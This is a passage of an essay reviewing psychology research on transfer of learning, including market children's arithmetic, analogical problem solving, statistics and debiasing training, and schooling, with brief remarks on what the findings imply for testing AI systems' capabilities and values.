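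### Moving away from the stall

In Delhi, the researchers also asked children about five imaginary sales, the first of which was most like the child's own work. The table shows the questions for a child who was selling carrots that day.

| Imaginary sale | Working children, % correct | Schoolchildren, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Carrots at today's price | 96 | 96 |
| Carrots at a new price | 88 | 98 |
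| Carrots at the new price, plus an unfamiliar good, both by the kilogram | 69 | 96 |
| Bananas, sold by the piece | 63 | 95 |
| Bananas plus another unfamiliar good, both by the piece | 61 | 94 |

The working children's scores fell by 35 points, even though all the problems were market arithmetic. The extra steps in some of the later problems could explain part of the decline, but unfamiliarity seems to have mattered more. Replacing carrots with bananas lowered the score from 88 to 63 between the second and fourth problems, which each involve a single good. Adding another good to the bananas lowered it by only two more points. The schoolchildren's scores barely changed, so the later problems were not much harder to calculate, at least for someone with paper.

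The decline was larger in Kolkata, where children who had made almost no errors in real sales solved only 52 percent of imaginary ones with other goods and prices, about the same as their score on written subtraction. Switching to these imaginary sales seems to have hurt their performance about as much as switching to school problems, although the two tests also differed in difficulty.

The children in Delhi also used paper more often as the problems became less familiar. Only 4 percent used it for an imaginary sale of their own goods, compared with 29 percent for two goods in familiar units, 41 percent for two goods in unfamiliar units and 58 percent for bare school sums. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the poor school scores mainly to the children abandoning methods they were good at for written ones they had never mastered. The figures fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler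 one, that children use paper whenever a problem is hard.

### Other explanations

The children probably didn't rely on memorized prices at their stalls, since the shoppers deliberately avoided common quantities such as 500 grams or a kilogram, and the children scored 88 percent for carrots at a new price. They didn't depend on help either. In Delhi, one child used a calculator, 2 percent got help from someone else at the stall, and nobody wrote anything down.

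Trying harder when real money is at stake does not seem to explain the children's results. The researchers randomly offered some of the working children in Delhi 10 rupees for each correct answer, on top of the 200 rupees everyone received for taking part, and those children scored no better on the school test. Offering schoolchildren gifts for correct answers made no significant difference either.

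To test whether stress was the problem, the researchers randomly divided 372 working children into four groups. One group did market problems before school problems, to put them at ease. Another heard encouraging remarks about how good market children are at mental arithmetic. A third had both treatments and the fourth had neither. The treated groups reported between 0.17 and 0.32 standard deviations less stress than the untreated one, but did no better at subtraction. This is good evidence that a little reassurance doesn't improve performance, but weaker evidence that stress doesn't matter, because the treatments reduced stress only slightly and only one of the three reductions was statistically significant.

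Lenient scoring probably raised the working children's market scores somewhat. In Delhi the researchers accepted prices that a child had rounded by a rupee or to a nearby multiple of five, because stallholders often do this. A post on the RIOT IQ forum about the paper suggests that this could explain much of the difference between market and school scores, since a child who answers 270 to 34 × 8 (which is 272) would be marked right at the stall but wrong on a school test. But the researchers applied the same rule to the schoolchildren's pretend sales, so it can't explain why those children did so badly. They also describe the rule only for the Delhi studies, and the gap between market and school was large in Kolkata too.

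The most serious limitation is that nobody assigned children at random to work in a market. Child labour is illegal in India, so the researchers had no list of working children to sample from and approached those they could find. In Kolkata, 84 of the 285 children they approached declined. The schoolchildren in the first Delhi comparison had completed about one more grade than the working children, which may account for some of their advantage on the school test.

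Families may also put the child who is best at mental arithmetic in charge of the money. Banerjee and colleagues think they have ruled out selection for mathematical skill, partly because the working children's school scores resembled those of other children in the region. In Kolkata, 32 percent of the working children could do the division, compared with 29 percent of fifth graders in rural West Bengal. But school scores are a poor measure of market arithmetic, so similar scores can't show that the sellers had only average talent for it. The study therefore can't establish how much of their skill came from working. The gap between market and school scores is more secure, because both scores come from the same child.

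### Street vendors in Brazil

Psychologists had found a similar gap in Brazil forty years earlier. In *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (1985), Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann studied five vendors aged 9 to 15 in Recife. The researchers posed as customers and asked 63 questions about real or possible purchases, and the children answered 98 percent correctly. Within a week the children took a formal test built from the same numbers and operations. They solved 74 percent of the word problems but only 37 percent of the arithmetic problems given without context.

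Five children is a tiny sample, but the two tests matched each other more closely than those in India did. The children always took the formal test second, so any benefit from practice should have narrowed the gap between their scores on the two tests.

In *Applications and Misapplications of Cognitive Psychology to Mathematics Education*, Anderson, Reder and Simon objected to drawing broad conclusions from this kind of study. They argued that the vendors' results showed at most that street skills don't carry over to school, not that school arithmetic is useless in the street. The Indian study tested whether school arithmetic carries over to the street, and its results partly support the objection. Schoolchildren with paper and time could solve most problems about sales, but not at the speed a customer would expect.

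Some evidence also suggests transfer from street to school. Saxe (1988), in *Candy Selling and Math Learning*, compared Brazilian children who sold candy with classmates of about the same age who didn't. In second grade the sellers solved more school problems correctly, almost entirely by regrouping, the method they used to add up banknotes. For instance, they would turn 28 + 26 into 20 + 20 and 8 + 6. By third grade the difference had shrunk, which Saxe attributes to school helping the other children catch up. In the other direction, older sellers with more schooling read written numbers better but were not significantly more accurate at the calculations involved in selling.

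Saxe's result may differ from the Indian one because his second graders did sums that a child can regroup mentally, whereas the Indian test included long division. His young sellers had also had less time to learn the written methods that the older Indian children tried to use. And because Saxe did not assign children to sell candy, his sellers may have been better at arithmetic to begin with.

### The same sum by different methods

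In *Revisiting Mathematics In and Out of School*, two of the Recife researchers, Carraher and Schliemann, later described how vendors subtract, using the example of 253 − 58. A vendor might take away 53 to reach 200, then take away the remaining 5 to get 195. A pupil using the school method starts with the right-hand column, finds that 8 is larger than 3, and borrows from the next column. Both methods work because a number can be broken into parts that are subtracted separately, but they share almost no steps.

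Whether Thorndike's theory of identical elements predicts transfer here depends on what counts as an element. If the elements are the laws of arithmetic, the children should have done well in both places, but if they are the steps of a method, the children should have done about as badly as they did. Anderson and colleagues describe experiments that give some independent support for counting steps. People learned several computer text editors one after another, and the number of procedural steps that two editors shared predicted how much faster people learned the second, even when the editors looked very different. So experimenters can sometimes count elements in advance, at least for tasks they can break down into explicit steps.

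The sellers' difficulty was also more than a failure to think of a method they already knew, since hints to imagine a bare sum as a sale or to round the numbers first made no measurable difference. Yet the gaps were small when Banerjee and colleagues gave children spoken additions and multiplications with the same numbers, once as bare sums and once in a concrete setting. The sellers scored 64 percent on the bare sums and 72 percent in the concrete setting, while the schoolchildren scored 78 percent on the bare sums and 73 percent in the concrete setting. These gaps are far smaller than those between a real sale and a written test, so the word "transfer" in the paper's title covers cases ranging from slight losses to near-total failure.

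A child can thus subtract fluently when giving change but fail at it on paper, and someone who saw only one score would badly misjudge the other. Language models' abilities are also uneven, so success or failure at a task in one format doesn't establish whether a model can do it in another. Like the memory-training experiments, the study has no bearing on values.

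## The radiation problem: knowledge that is present but not used

Hints to treat a written sum as a sale did not help the Indian market children. But in laboratory experiments on American students, a one-sentence hint raised the share who solved a problem from 20 to 92 percent. The students already had the knowledge they needed, but most didn't use it until someone told them it might be relevant.

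The psychologist Karl Duncker devised the radiation problem. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't operate on. High-intensity rays would destroy the tumour, but also the healthy tissue they pass through. Low-intensity rays would harm neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at the same time, so that they add up to full strength only where they meet. Only two of Duncker's 42 participants thought of this, both after prompting.

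Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students the same idea in the form of a war story. A general needs his whole army to capture a dictator's fortress. Many roads lead to the fortress from different directions, but the dictator has mined them so that small groups can pass safely and a large force cannot. The general splits his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive at the same time.

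In one experiment with 143 students, 8 percent of those who got no story proposed converging rays, compared with 76 percent of those who read about the general. The students who read the story could look back at it and were told that it might help.

Gick and Holyoak then made the story's relevance less obvious. They had 27 students memorize three stories, supposedly to test their recall, with the general's placed between one about wine merchants and one about twins who play pranks. After a short break, they gave the students the tumour problem. Eleven of the 12 students who were told that one of the stories might give them a hint found the solution, compared with only 3 of the 15 who weren't told this. Two of those three gave partial solutions and said they hadn't considered using the stories, so perhaps one student in 15 had noticed the connection.

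When the general's story was the only one to memorize, 43 percent of students found the solution before the hint and 76 percent had found it by the end. Those who had already worked on the tumour problem for ten minutes before reading the story were no more likely than the rest to see the connection. Ten others followed the same procedure with an irrelevant story, and none of them found the solution after reading it, so extra time doesn't explain the improvement.

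Holyoak and Koh's *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (1987) reports typical solution rates of about 10 percent without the story, 30 percent with the story, and 75 percent with the story and a hint. Bauernschmidt later repeated the 1980 experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that students did significantly better with a hint.

### Where the students got stuck

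To use the general's story, a student has to

1. notice that the story is relevant to the tumour;
2. recall how the general solved his problem;
3. map one situation onto the other, so that the fortress corresponds to the tumour and the army to the rays;
4. apply the solution, which means turning "divide the army" into something a doctor can do with rays.

Applying the solution takes some thought, because rays don't seem divisible. Duncker's participants found the solution more often when he wrote "particles" instead of "rays".

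In the experiment with three stories, most students without the hint failed to notice that the general's story was relevant to the radiation problem. They had remembered the story about as well as the students with the hint, recalling 34 of its 43 statements compared with 32. Nearly all the students with the hint mapped the story onto the problem and applied it, even though the hint didn't explain which story to use or how, so those steps weren't the obstacle. In Barnett and Ceci's scheme, the hint reduced the memory demands of the task but left the subject matter as distant as before.

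The hint also made the search much shorter. A student who had it could try three stories in turn, but nobody can try everything they remember, as Gick and Holyoak acknowledge.

Noticing a connection doesn't guarantee a good answer. In another version of the story, the general spreads out his army only to put on an impressive parade, and 49 percent of students who read it proposed converging rays, compared with 76 percent of those who read the attack version. In a third version, he digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of the ten students who read it suggested operating to clear a path for the rays, or inserting a tube, even though the problem rules out an operation. So did five of ten students who read no story. The tunnel story may have encouraged a bad idea, but the groups are too small to be sure.

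### What brings a story to mind

Holyoak and Koh found much more transfer with a problem that looked like the original. Their 21 students had a psychology textbook that explained the radiation problem and its solution. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, they read in a laboratory about an expensive lightbulb with a broken filament. A strong laser could mend the filament but would shatter the glass around it, and a weak one would do nothing. Although nobody mentioned the course, 81 percent of the students proposed using several weak lasers from different directions, compared with one of ten students whose textbooks didn't cover the radiation problem.

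A laser resembles an X-ray far more than an army does. Holyoak and Koh suggest that each feature of a new problem activates memories that share it, and that a memory comes to mind once it shares enough features with the problem. Some features are structural, meaning that they determine whether a solution will work, such as a target surrounded by something fragile. Others are surface features, such as whether the target is a tumour or a fortress. In a second experiment, both kinds affected whether people thought of the earlier problem on their own. Once people knew it was relevant, structural features mattered more.

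A person can therefore remember a story that would help them solve a problem, yet be reminded of a different story that only resembles the problem on the surface. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) likewise conclude in *Reviving inert knowledge* that people seem to be reminded of past situations mostly by surface similarities, such as similar characters and settings.

### Why comparing two stories helped

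One way around this is to learn the idea with less of the story attached. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) first tried this with a single story. They asked students to summarize it, or added a statement of the principle or a diagram, but none of these helped much. They had more success when students read two stories and wrote down how they were alike. The second story might be about a fire chief who has a circle of people throw buckets of water on a blaze all at once. Soldiers and buckets have little in common, so comparing the stories leaves a student with the idea of many small forces reaching one target together from different sides. Psychologists call such an outline a schema, and this one fits both the tumour and the fortress.

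Comparing two stories seems to matter more than having a second story. In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) had some students compare the two stories and others only read and summarize them. Before any hint, 47 percent of the students who compared the stories solved the tumour problem, versus 16 percent of the others. The students who compared the stories also spent more effort on them, which could explain some of the difference.

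In later experiments, Catrambone and Holyoak separated the stories from the tumour problem with an unrelated task, such as a questionnaire, and sometimes with a week's delay as well.

| Preparation | Delay | Solved before hint, % | Solved in total, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read two stories | None | 16 | 74 |
| Compared two stories | None | 47 | 68 |
| Compared two stories | 30 minutes | 11 | 71 |
| Compared two stories | One week | 7 | 47 |
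| Compared two stories; tumour problem reworded | One week | 23 | 62 |
| Three examples and detailed questions; tumour problem reworded | One week | 74 | 91 |

Spending half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire removed the benefit of comparing the stories. The students still remembered the stories, since 71 percent succeeded once they had the hint. Catrambone and Holyoak blame the change of context more than the passage of time. They cite an experiment by Spencer and Weisberg in which students got the stories from an experimenter and the tumour problem from their instructor, as a class demonstration. Almost none of those students saw the connection without a hint.

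The 74 percent in the last row shows that people can use a distant analogy after a week without anyone pointing it out, but these students had a lot of help. Without guidance, students had often written down irrelevant similarities, such as a hero who saves the day. The detailed questions directed students to the goals, obstacles and methods that the stories shared. The new wording of the tumour problem said that the rays must arrive "all at once", which is a reminder of the general's attack. Only 23 students took part, and the experiment can't show whether the questions or the third example produced the result.

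The content of the students' comparisons gives some support to the idea that a schema is what transfers. In the experiment that introduced the new wording, 40 percent of those who had mentioned some part of the shared solution solved the tumour problem without a hint, compared with 6 percent of the others. This could partly be a selection effect, because people with higher fluid intelligence tend to notice such analogies more often anyway. Stronger evidence comes from Gentner and colleagues, who found that comparing two cases also helps people recall past events with the same structure. Those memories were formed before the comparison, so it must have improved how people searched for them, not how they stored them.

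### Whether a solution after a hint is transfer

Detterman objected in 1993 that an experiment does not show transfer if it points people to the source. He defined transfer as "the degree to which a behavior will be repeated in a new situation", and a student who uses a story because the instructions recommend it is partly following instructions. Bransford and Schwartz also quote his view that studies claiming to find transfer succeed only "by the most generous of criteria". He advised teachers, "if you want people to learn something, teach it to them", in a passage reprinted by the economics website Econlib (2011).

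He is right that the figure after a hint is a poor guide to how often people use what they know in ordinary life, where nobody tells an engineer which lecture to remember. But the hint doesn't help someone who hasn't read the right story, as the ten students with the irrelevant one showed. Those who had read the right story did apply an idea from warfare to medicine. On Holyoak and Koh's typical figures, the story raised the solution rate by 20 percentage points without the hint and by 65 with it. The transfer ratio for the same learning would therefore be about three times as high in an experiment that included the hint.

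Bransford and Schwartz count the radiation experiments among the tests they compare to a sequestered jury. They would rather measure how quickly and how well people learn something new, which they call preparation for future learning. The usual test of a newly qualified teacher would be whether she can use the methods from her training in a classroom without coaching. Bransford and Schwartz would also want to know whether she learns from her first months in the job, for example by arranging for colleagues to coach her.

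Bransford and Schwartz's test is closer to most people's working lives, but it doesn't answer Detterman's point about noticing, because books and colleagues often supply the hint. Someone may learn very quickly once shown what is relevant and still never think of it alone. They accept that transfer is relatively rare if it means repeating a behaviour in a new situation.

### Missing knowledge and unretrieved knowledge

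People can thus fail to transfer knowledge either because they lack it or because nothing reminded them of it, and they get the same score either way. Four of Holyoak and Koh's 21 students failed to mend the lightbulb. Three of those four also failed the radiation problem when they got it immediately afterwards, so those three had probably never learned the solution. By contrast, most of the students who missed the connection with the general had learned his solution and could recite it. More teaching would help people who lack the knowledge, while people who have it need a reminder, or a way of learning it that makes it easier to recall.

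The same distinction applies to values. Suppose a town councillor believes that nobody should judge a contest in which they have a stake, and would never judge a baking competition that her son had entered. The council then votes on where to put a bus stop, and one of the proposed sites would save her a ten-minute walk. She votes for it without thinking of her principle, because a discussion of bus routes doesn't look like a contest. If a colleague mentions where she lives and she withdraws her vote in embarrassment, she probably held the principle all along. If she can't see why her address matters, she may have only a narrow rule about competitions. Bauernschmidt compares noticing an analogy to remembering to do something one had intended to do, and the first case is a lapse of that kind.

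A reminder is a less reliable test of values than of problem-solving. A student can't produce the converging-rays solution just to please an experimenter, but the councillor may withdraw her vote only because she now knows that someone is watching. She may also have thought of the principle during the discussion and ignored it, whereas the students had no reason to ignore a solution. Studies that record only what people did can't tell these possibilities apart.

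This also complicates any comparison between capabilities and values. A capability test can reasonably include a hint, but a value test can't, because it has to measure what a system does unprompted. About 75 percent of students could use the general's idea with a hint, and about 30 percent without one. If researchers give an AI system helpful instructions when they test its skills but no reminders when they test its values, its skills will seem to generalize further even if it learned both equally well. A system that has learned a value but doesn't apply it unprompted can still cause harm, but that failure would be weak support for Soares's explanation, in which training fails to give the system the right objectives.

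## Statistics courses, schooling and reading lessons

Most students who had read the general's story needed a hint before they used it to solve the tumour problem. Some other kinds of teaching have changed how people handle problems outside the classroom, even when nobody gave them a hint. The best evidence comes from statistics courses, schooling itself, and a reading programme that raised children's mathematics scores.

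### A statistics course and a telephone survey

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, studied two related ideas. The law of large numbers is the rule that a large random sample is more likely than a small one to resemble the population it came from. Regression to the mean is the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one, because luck usually helped produce the extreme one.

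The researchers chose 193 men from an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan and telephoned half of them in the first week of the semester and half in the last. The interviewer said she was running a campus survey of opinions on sports. After some genuine opinion questions, she asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. Many students said something like "he's resting on his laurels". A statistical answer was that performance varies from year to year and the player had just had an exceptional one. The share of students who gave a statistical answer rose from 16 percent in the first week to 37 percent in the last. A second question asked why the best batting average two weeks into a season is around .450, when nobody has ever finished a season that high. The share giving a statistical answer to that question rose from 50 to 70 percent.

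None of the students voiced suspicion that the call was connected to their course. Bishop, Feltz and Conway later calculated the gains at about 0.48 and 0.42 standard deviations in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (2026). In Barnett and Ceci's terms, the students had to recall a principle and see that it applied, doing so in a different place, for a different purpose and in conversation instead of on paper.

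The course made no difference to students' answers to two other questions. One asked whether the better of two squash players should prefer a long or a short tie-breaker (long, because it leaves less to luck). The other asked for criticism of a large study of whether marriage harms athletes. Fong and colleagues had no explanation for these failures. If both count as zero gain, the average gain over the four questions was about 10 percentage points. They didn't telephone students taking other courses, so a semester of college could have produced some of the improvement, though it is hard to see why that would change people's views on batting averages.

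### Twenty-five minutes with gumballs

In the laboratory, Fong and colleagues could separate the effect of teaching from that of a reminder. They gave 347 adults and high school students 15 everyday problems that the law of large numbers could help with. Beforehand, some read about sampling and watched an experimenter draw gumballs from an urn in samples of 1, 4 and 25. Others studied three worked examples, and others did both, which took about 25 minutes.

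| Preparation | Statistical answers, % |
|---|---|
| None | 42 |
| One-sentence definition of the law | 44 |
| Explanation and gumballs | 56 |
| Worked examples | 54 |
| Both | 64 |

The one-sentence definition was in effect a hint, but it didn't help the people who got it. A hint worked in the radiation experiments because the students already had the solution in memory. Here, people apparently had to learn something before a hint could help.

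A second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, tested how far the learning spread. Each trained student got the explanation plus worked examples from one of three areas: chance devices such as slot machines, measurable performance such as sports results, or personal judgments such as which college to choose. Untrained students gave statistical answers 53 percent of the time, and the three trained groups did so 72, 81 and 79 percent of the time. No group did especially well in the area its examples came from, so the transfer ratio between these areas was about 1, twenty times the figure for memory training.

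Fong and colleagues warn against expecting this everywhere. The areas were very broad, the test came right after the lesson, and they had left out problems so hard that almost no untrained person answers them statistically. Trained people had also been told that the law might help, so only the telephone survey shows anyone thinking of it unaided. The lesson also had a small drawback. On three problems where the sample was large enough, about 16 percent of trained people complained that it was too small, compared with about 10 percent of the others.

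### What different degrees teach

If a course in statistics changes how people reason, students of different subjects should come to reason differently. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) tested 24 psychology, 87 medical, 77 law and 18 chemistry students at Michigan when they began graduate study and again two years later.

One set of questions covered statistics and research methods. In one, a mayor defends an unpopular police chief by pointing out that crime has fallen by 12 percent since his appointment. The student must pick the fact that most weakens the claim, which is that crime fell by 18 percent in the two nearest cities of similar size. Another set covered conditional reasoning, or working out what would break a rule of the form "if this, then that". In one, an official must check that every passenger entering the Philippines has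 had a cholera vaccination. The official has four forms, each with a passenger's status on one side and vaccinations on the other, and needs to turn over only the one marked "entering" and the one that lists only typhoid.

The psychology students improved dramatically on statistics and methods, and the medical students improved substantially. The law and chemistry students didn't improve significantly. The psychology, medical and law students also improved on conditional reasoning, but the chemistry students didn't.

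A standard objection to research of this kind is that students are also getting older. *College And Critical Thinking* (2015), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes a 1987 review which found that final-year students are probably better at critical thinking than first-years, but that it is hard to separate the effect of college from "the maturational effects that occur despite college". Comparing students in different fields largely answers this objection, because the chemistry students also aged two years. Selection is harder to rule out because students chose their own fields, but those who took both tests had started out about equal across fields in both kinds of reasoning.

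The small samples are a bigger worry, because eighteen chemists are too few to establish that chemistry doesn't teach this kind of reasoning. When Lehman and colleagues compared first-year and third-year students at UCLA, the chemists again showed little difference (29 and 34 percent correct on statistics and methods), but psychology as a whole had a smaller effect than at Michigan. Lehman and colleagues then divided the psychologists by branch. Those in social, clinical and similar branches scored 41 percent in the first year and 64 percent in the third, while those in physiological and experimental branches showed no gain. The division makes sense, but the researchers made it after seeing the results, and the groups had only 8 to 17 people.

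Lehman and colleagues concluded that a version of formal discipline is correct after all, but their results fit Thorndike better than that conclusion suggests. Chemistry is as demanding as psychology, so if hard study strengthened the mind, the chemistry students should have improved too. Students seem to have improved where their course had taught the rule a question required. Psychology students learn about control groups, and law students regularly work with permissions and obligations.

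A later study is hard to reconcile even with this explanation. In 1990 Lehman and Nisbett followed undergraduates and found that students of natural science and the humanities improved at conditional reasoning, while social science students did not. This was almost the reverse of the pattern among graduate students. The gains correlated with the number of mathematics courses a student had taken.

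In *Can Reasoning Be Taught?* by Callan, Grotzer and colleagues, Nisbett reports that a course in formal logic did not improve undergraduates' conditional reasoning about everyday problems, and neither did two years of graduate study in philosophy. A single economics course did not make students more likely to ignore sunk costs, which are costs already paid that cannot be recovered, but a session on sunk costs lasting less than an hour did. Those students still did better than untrained ones two weeks later, when researchers questioned them in what was presented as an opinion poll. Nisbett's explanation is that people already have a rough version of some rules, such as the law of large numbers, and teaching improves it, but they have no rough version of much of formal logic.

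### Training against biased decisions

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether training improves people's decisions, rather than their answers to questions. They gave 290 graduate students in three professional programmes a single training session against confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes. At another time, the students worked on a business case about whether to enter a car race. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after managers had overlooked evidence that cold weather damaged its seals. Nobody told the students that the case was related to the training.

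Because of the timetable, some students had the training before the case and some after it. Those trained before the case were 19 percent less likely to choose the inferior option (copies of the abstract from 2019 give 29 percent). According to *Debiasing Your Decisions*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, the reduction was as strong after 43 days or more as after 11. Trained students also wrote fewer statements in favour of racing.

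Assignment by timetable is not random, although it is hard to see how it would sort students by bias. A more serious problem is that the experiment used only one case, in which the better choice was to hold back, so training that simply made people cautious would have produced the same result.

Bishop and colleagues guarded against that in a later field experiment on different biases. They compared 113 students in critical thinking classes with 284 in other introductory philosophy classes. The students rated, from 1 to 7, how well a set of facts supported a conclusion. In one item, Moldova passes a law against crime, crime falls by 3 percent over two years, and the conclusion is that the law worked. The table covers the 94 students who answered again, with new questions, 16 months after the course. A low rating is correct for every argument in it.

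| Error in the argument | Trained students: before, after, 16 months later | Other students: before, after, 16 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring a cause from a correlation | 4.5, 2.3, 3.4 | 4.3, 4.3, 5.0 |
| Ignoring regression to the mean | 4.8, 2.0, 3.2 | 4.8, 4.9, 4.3 |
| Counting sunk costs | 4.8, 1.5, 1.9 | 5.6, 5.4, 4.2 |
| Ignoring better alternatives | 5.5, 2.4, 2.3 | 5.3, 5.5, 5.0 |
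| Expecting luck to even out | 2.0, 1.9, 1.9 | 2.2, 2.4, 2.5 |

Among all 397 students, the effects on the first four errors at the end of the semester ranged from 0.91 to 2.01 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of research. Students rarely made the fifth error to begin with. Trained students rated two sound arguments about as highly as before, so they had not just become suspicious of every argument.

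The class spent most of its time on noticing when an idea applies, the step where people failed in the radiation experiments. The teacher introduced each rule with a case so easy that students proposed the rule themselves, such as one about someone who opens one of three envelopes, finds $5 and takes it without looking in the other two. For the rest of the semester, students worked on harder cases that mixed the different rules, and when they missed one, the teacher might ask whether it was like the envelopes.

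But the test also resembled the lessons much more than a telephone call about baseball did. It had one question per error, in a format that never changed, and it came from the researchers, one of whom taught the classes. Students had chosen their own courses, and only 28 trained students answered the final survey. By then the gap on regression to the mean, the topic of the baseball questions, had shrunk to about 0.6 standard deviations.

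### A year of school

Schooling is the longest and most varied training that most people get. People who stay in school longer have higher IQs, but clever children also tend to stay longer. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people, using only studies with one of three designs that account for this selection effect.

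| Design | Who is compared | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier test | People with the same score in childhood who went on to get different amounts of schooling | 1.2 |
| Change in the law | People who reached leaving age just before and just after the government raised it | 2.1 |
| Birthday cutoff | Children of almost the same age, some of whom were born just in time to start school a year earlier | 5.2 |

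IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so these gains are between 0.08 and 0.35 standard deviations. Each design has a weakness. Two children with equal scores at 11 may differ in ambition or family income, which could affect both how long they stay in school and how they score later. A government that raises the school-leaving age may improve its schools in other ways at the same time. The birthday method gives the strongest evidence of cause, because a few days' difference in age is close to chance, but it mostly measures children while they are still at school, and some of the gain may fade. Still, all three designs find gains, and their weaknesses are different.

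Whether schooling's effect on IQ scores counts as far transfer depends on which abilities improved. Schools teach vocabulary and arithmetic, and many IQ tests include both. If schooling raised the general factor, scores should rise on every kind of test, especially those that depend most on that factor. If it taught many separate skills, the gains should be more uneven. Ritchie, Bates and Deary compared these possibilities in 2015, using data from about 1,100 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and a range of tests at around 70. In the best-fitting model, education improved particular skills directly and had no effect on the general factor.

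That result comes from one group of people, and the conclusion depends on which statistical model fits best. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob did find gains on every broad type of test they examined, but either a general improvement or a broad curriculum would produce that pattern. Thorndike expected the second, writing in 1906 that "training the mind means the development of thousands of particular independent capacities" (quoted in Lehman and colleagues).

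### Learning to program

*The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2019) combined 105 studies and found much more positive results than most of the early work on LOGO. The average gain was 0.75 standard deviations on tests close to programming and 0.47 on distant ones. Creative thinking, mathematics and the ability to monitor one's own thinking benefited most, while literacy and school achievement benefited least.

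The far estimate is about 0.6 times the near one, much higher than even the uncorrected ratio for memory training. However, the effects were significantly larger when the control group did nothing than when it had some other instruction, and larger in published studies than in unpublished ones. The same two problems accounted for nearly all the apparent far transfer from memory training. Programming may well help mathematics more than the n-back does, since programmers work with variables and break problems into steps, but the estimate of 0.47 is probably too high.

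### Reading lessons and mathematics scores

The Model of Reading Engagement (MORE) produced far transfer, measured by ordinary state tests, in a randomized trial. James Kim and colleagues designed it to build young children's vocabulary and knowledge in science and social studies through lessons, books read aloud, books to take home and an app. They randomly assigned 30 schools in a large district in the south-eastern United States to use the programme or carry on as usual, and 2,870 first graders took part. When the pandemic closed the schools, the control pupils also received the third-grade lessons, so the trial compares three years of MORE with one.

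*Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement* (Gilbert and Kim, 2026) analysed the 2,073 pupils with fourth-grade mathematics scores. MORE raised third-grade reading by 0.13 standard deviations and fourth-grade mathematics, measured 14 months after the programme ended, by 0.14. The transfer ratio is therefore about 1, but both gains are small enough that the true ratio could be much higher or lower. With only 30 schools randomly assigned, the control schools happened to start about 0.23 standard deviations ahead. The analysis adjusts for this imbalance, which Gilbert and Kim argue makes their estimate conservative.

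They then asked how much of the effect on mathematics passed through reading. The calculation has three steps.

1. MORE raised third-grade reading by 0.126 standard deviations.
2. Among pupils with similar backgrounds and first-grade scores, a pupil one standard deviation better at reading in third grade scored 0.56 higher in mathematics a year later.
3. Multiplying the two gives 0.071, about half of the total effect. The other half, 0.078, did not pass through reading and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

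Random assignment protects the first step but not the second, because nobody assigned children to be good readers. Something else that changed between first and third grade, such as concentration, could have improved both subjects. Gilbert and Kim calculate that such a factor would need a correlation of about 0.34 with both reading and mathematics to make the link statistically insignificant. That is high, but by their own figures it is about what researchers have found for mental self-control. When they also adjusted for third-grade mathematics, the part of the effect that passed through reading fell from 0.07 to 0.04. "About half" is therefore a rough figure and may be an upper limit. Enjoyment of reading and social and emotional skills explained essentially none of the effect.

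Reading could matter so much because of how the mathematics test was written. The versions the state has released contain no bare arithmetic. In one question, a cafeteria manager orders 1,251 cartons of milk on Monday, which is 879 more than he orders on Thursday, and the pupil must find Thursday's number. The answer is 1,251 − 879 = 372. A child who adds because she sees the word "more" will get 2,130, even if her arithmetic is good.

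Such a test measures reading among other skills. Gilbert and Kim describe three views of what counts as far transfer. On the first, any gain in a subject the programme didn't teach counts, so the whole 0.14 counts. On the second, which they prefer, transfer means using a particular skill in a new setting, so the half that came through reading counts. On the third, understanding a word problem is just more reading, so only the other half could be far transfer.

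The third view is too strict if it implies that the result is trivial. Children learned to read about science and social studies and then did better in another subject more than a year later, which is what a school would want. But the view is right about the distance of the transfer, because much of what the children had to do stayed the same when the subject changed. A separate score for bare calculation would show how far the benefit extended, but Gilbert and Kim didn't have the answers to individual questions. They cite an experiment by Fuchs and colleagues (2024) in which lessons on how texts are organized raised reading scores by about one standard deviation and word-problem scores by about half of one. The children's knowledge of text structure accounted for the transfer, which supports the view that reading helped because the mathematics questions required it.

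### What the successes have in common

In nearly every success, the training taught something that people then used in the distant task. The statistics students used regression to the mean to explain a rookie's second season, and the MORE pupils used their reading to understand a question about milk. On this interpretation, Thorndike's theory still holds if a general rule can count as an element that two tasks share. The rule still has to apply to the new task, which is why two years of chemistry did not help with a question about a police chief.

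People also have to be able to recognize the rule in an unfamiliar setting. Nisbett suggested that teaching works best on rules people already partly know, which would explain why statistics transferred and formal logic did not. Varied practice helps for the same reason that comparing two stories did, and the critical thinking class provided a semester of it. Fong and colleagues did find that a purely abstract explanation worked about as well as worked examples, but they tested people immediately afterwards, while the rule was fresh in their minds.

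Long training is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. A single training session changed people's decisions in the racing case weeks later, but a whole course in logic had no effect. Length probably matters most when training has to build many separate skills, as schooling and MORE did.

These results support Soares's argument about capabilities more than the memory experiments did. Fong and colleagues think people learn the law of large numbers because it is useful in so many situations, and Soares expects AI systems to acquire general habits of thought for a similar reason. The human evidence gives less support to his expectation that almost any training will produce such habits. Students of chemistry, logic and introductory economics all worked hard at something difficult, but they reasoned no better than before on the problems these researchers set them.

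## Honesty across situations: schoolchildren and ethics professors

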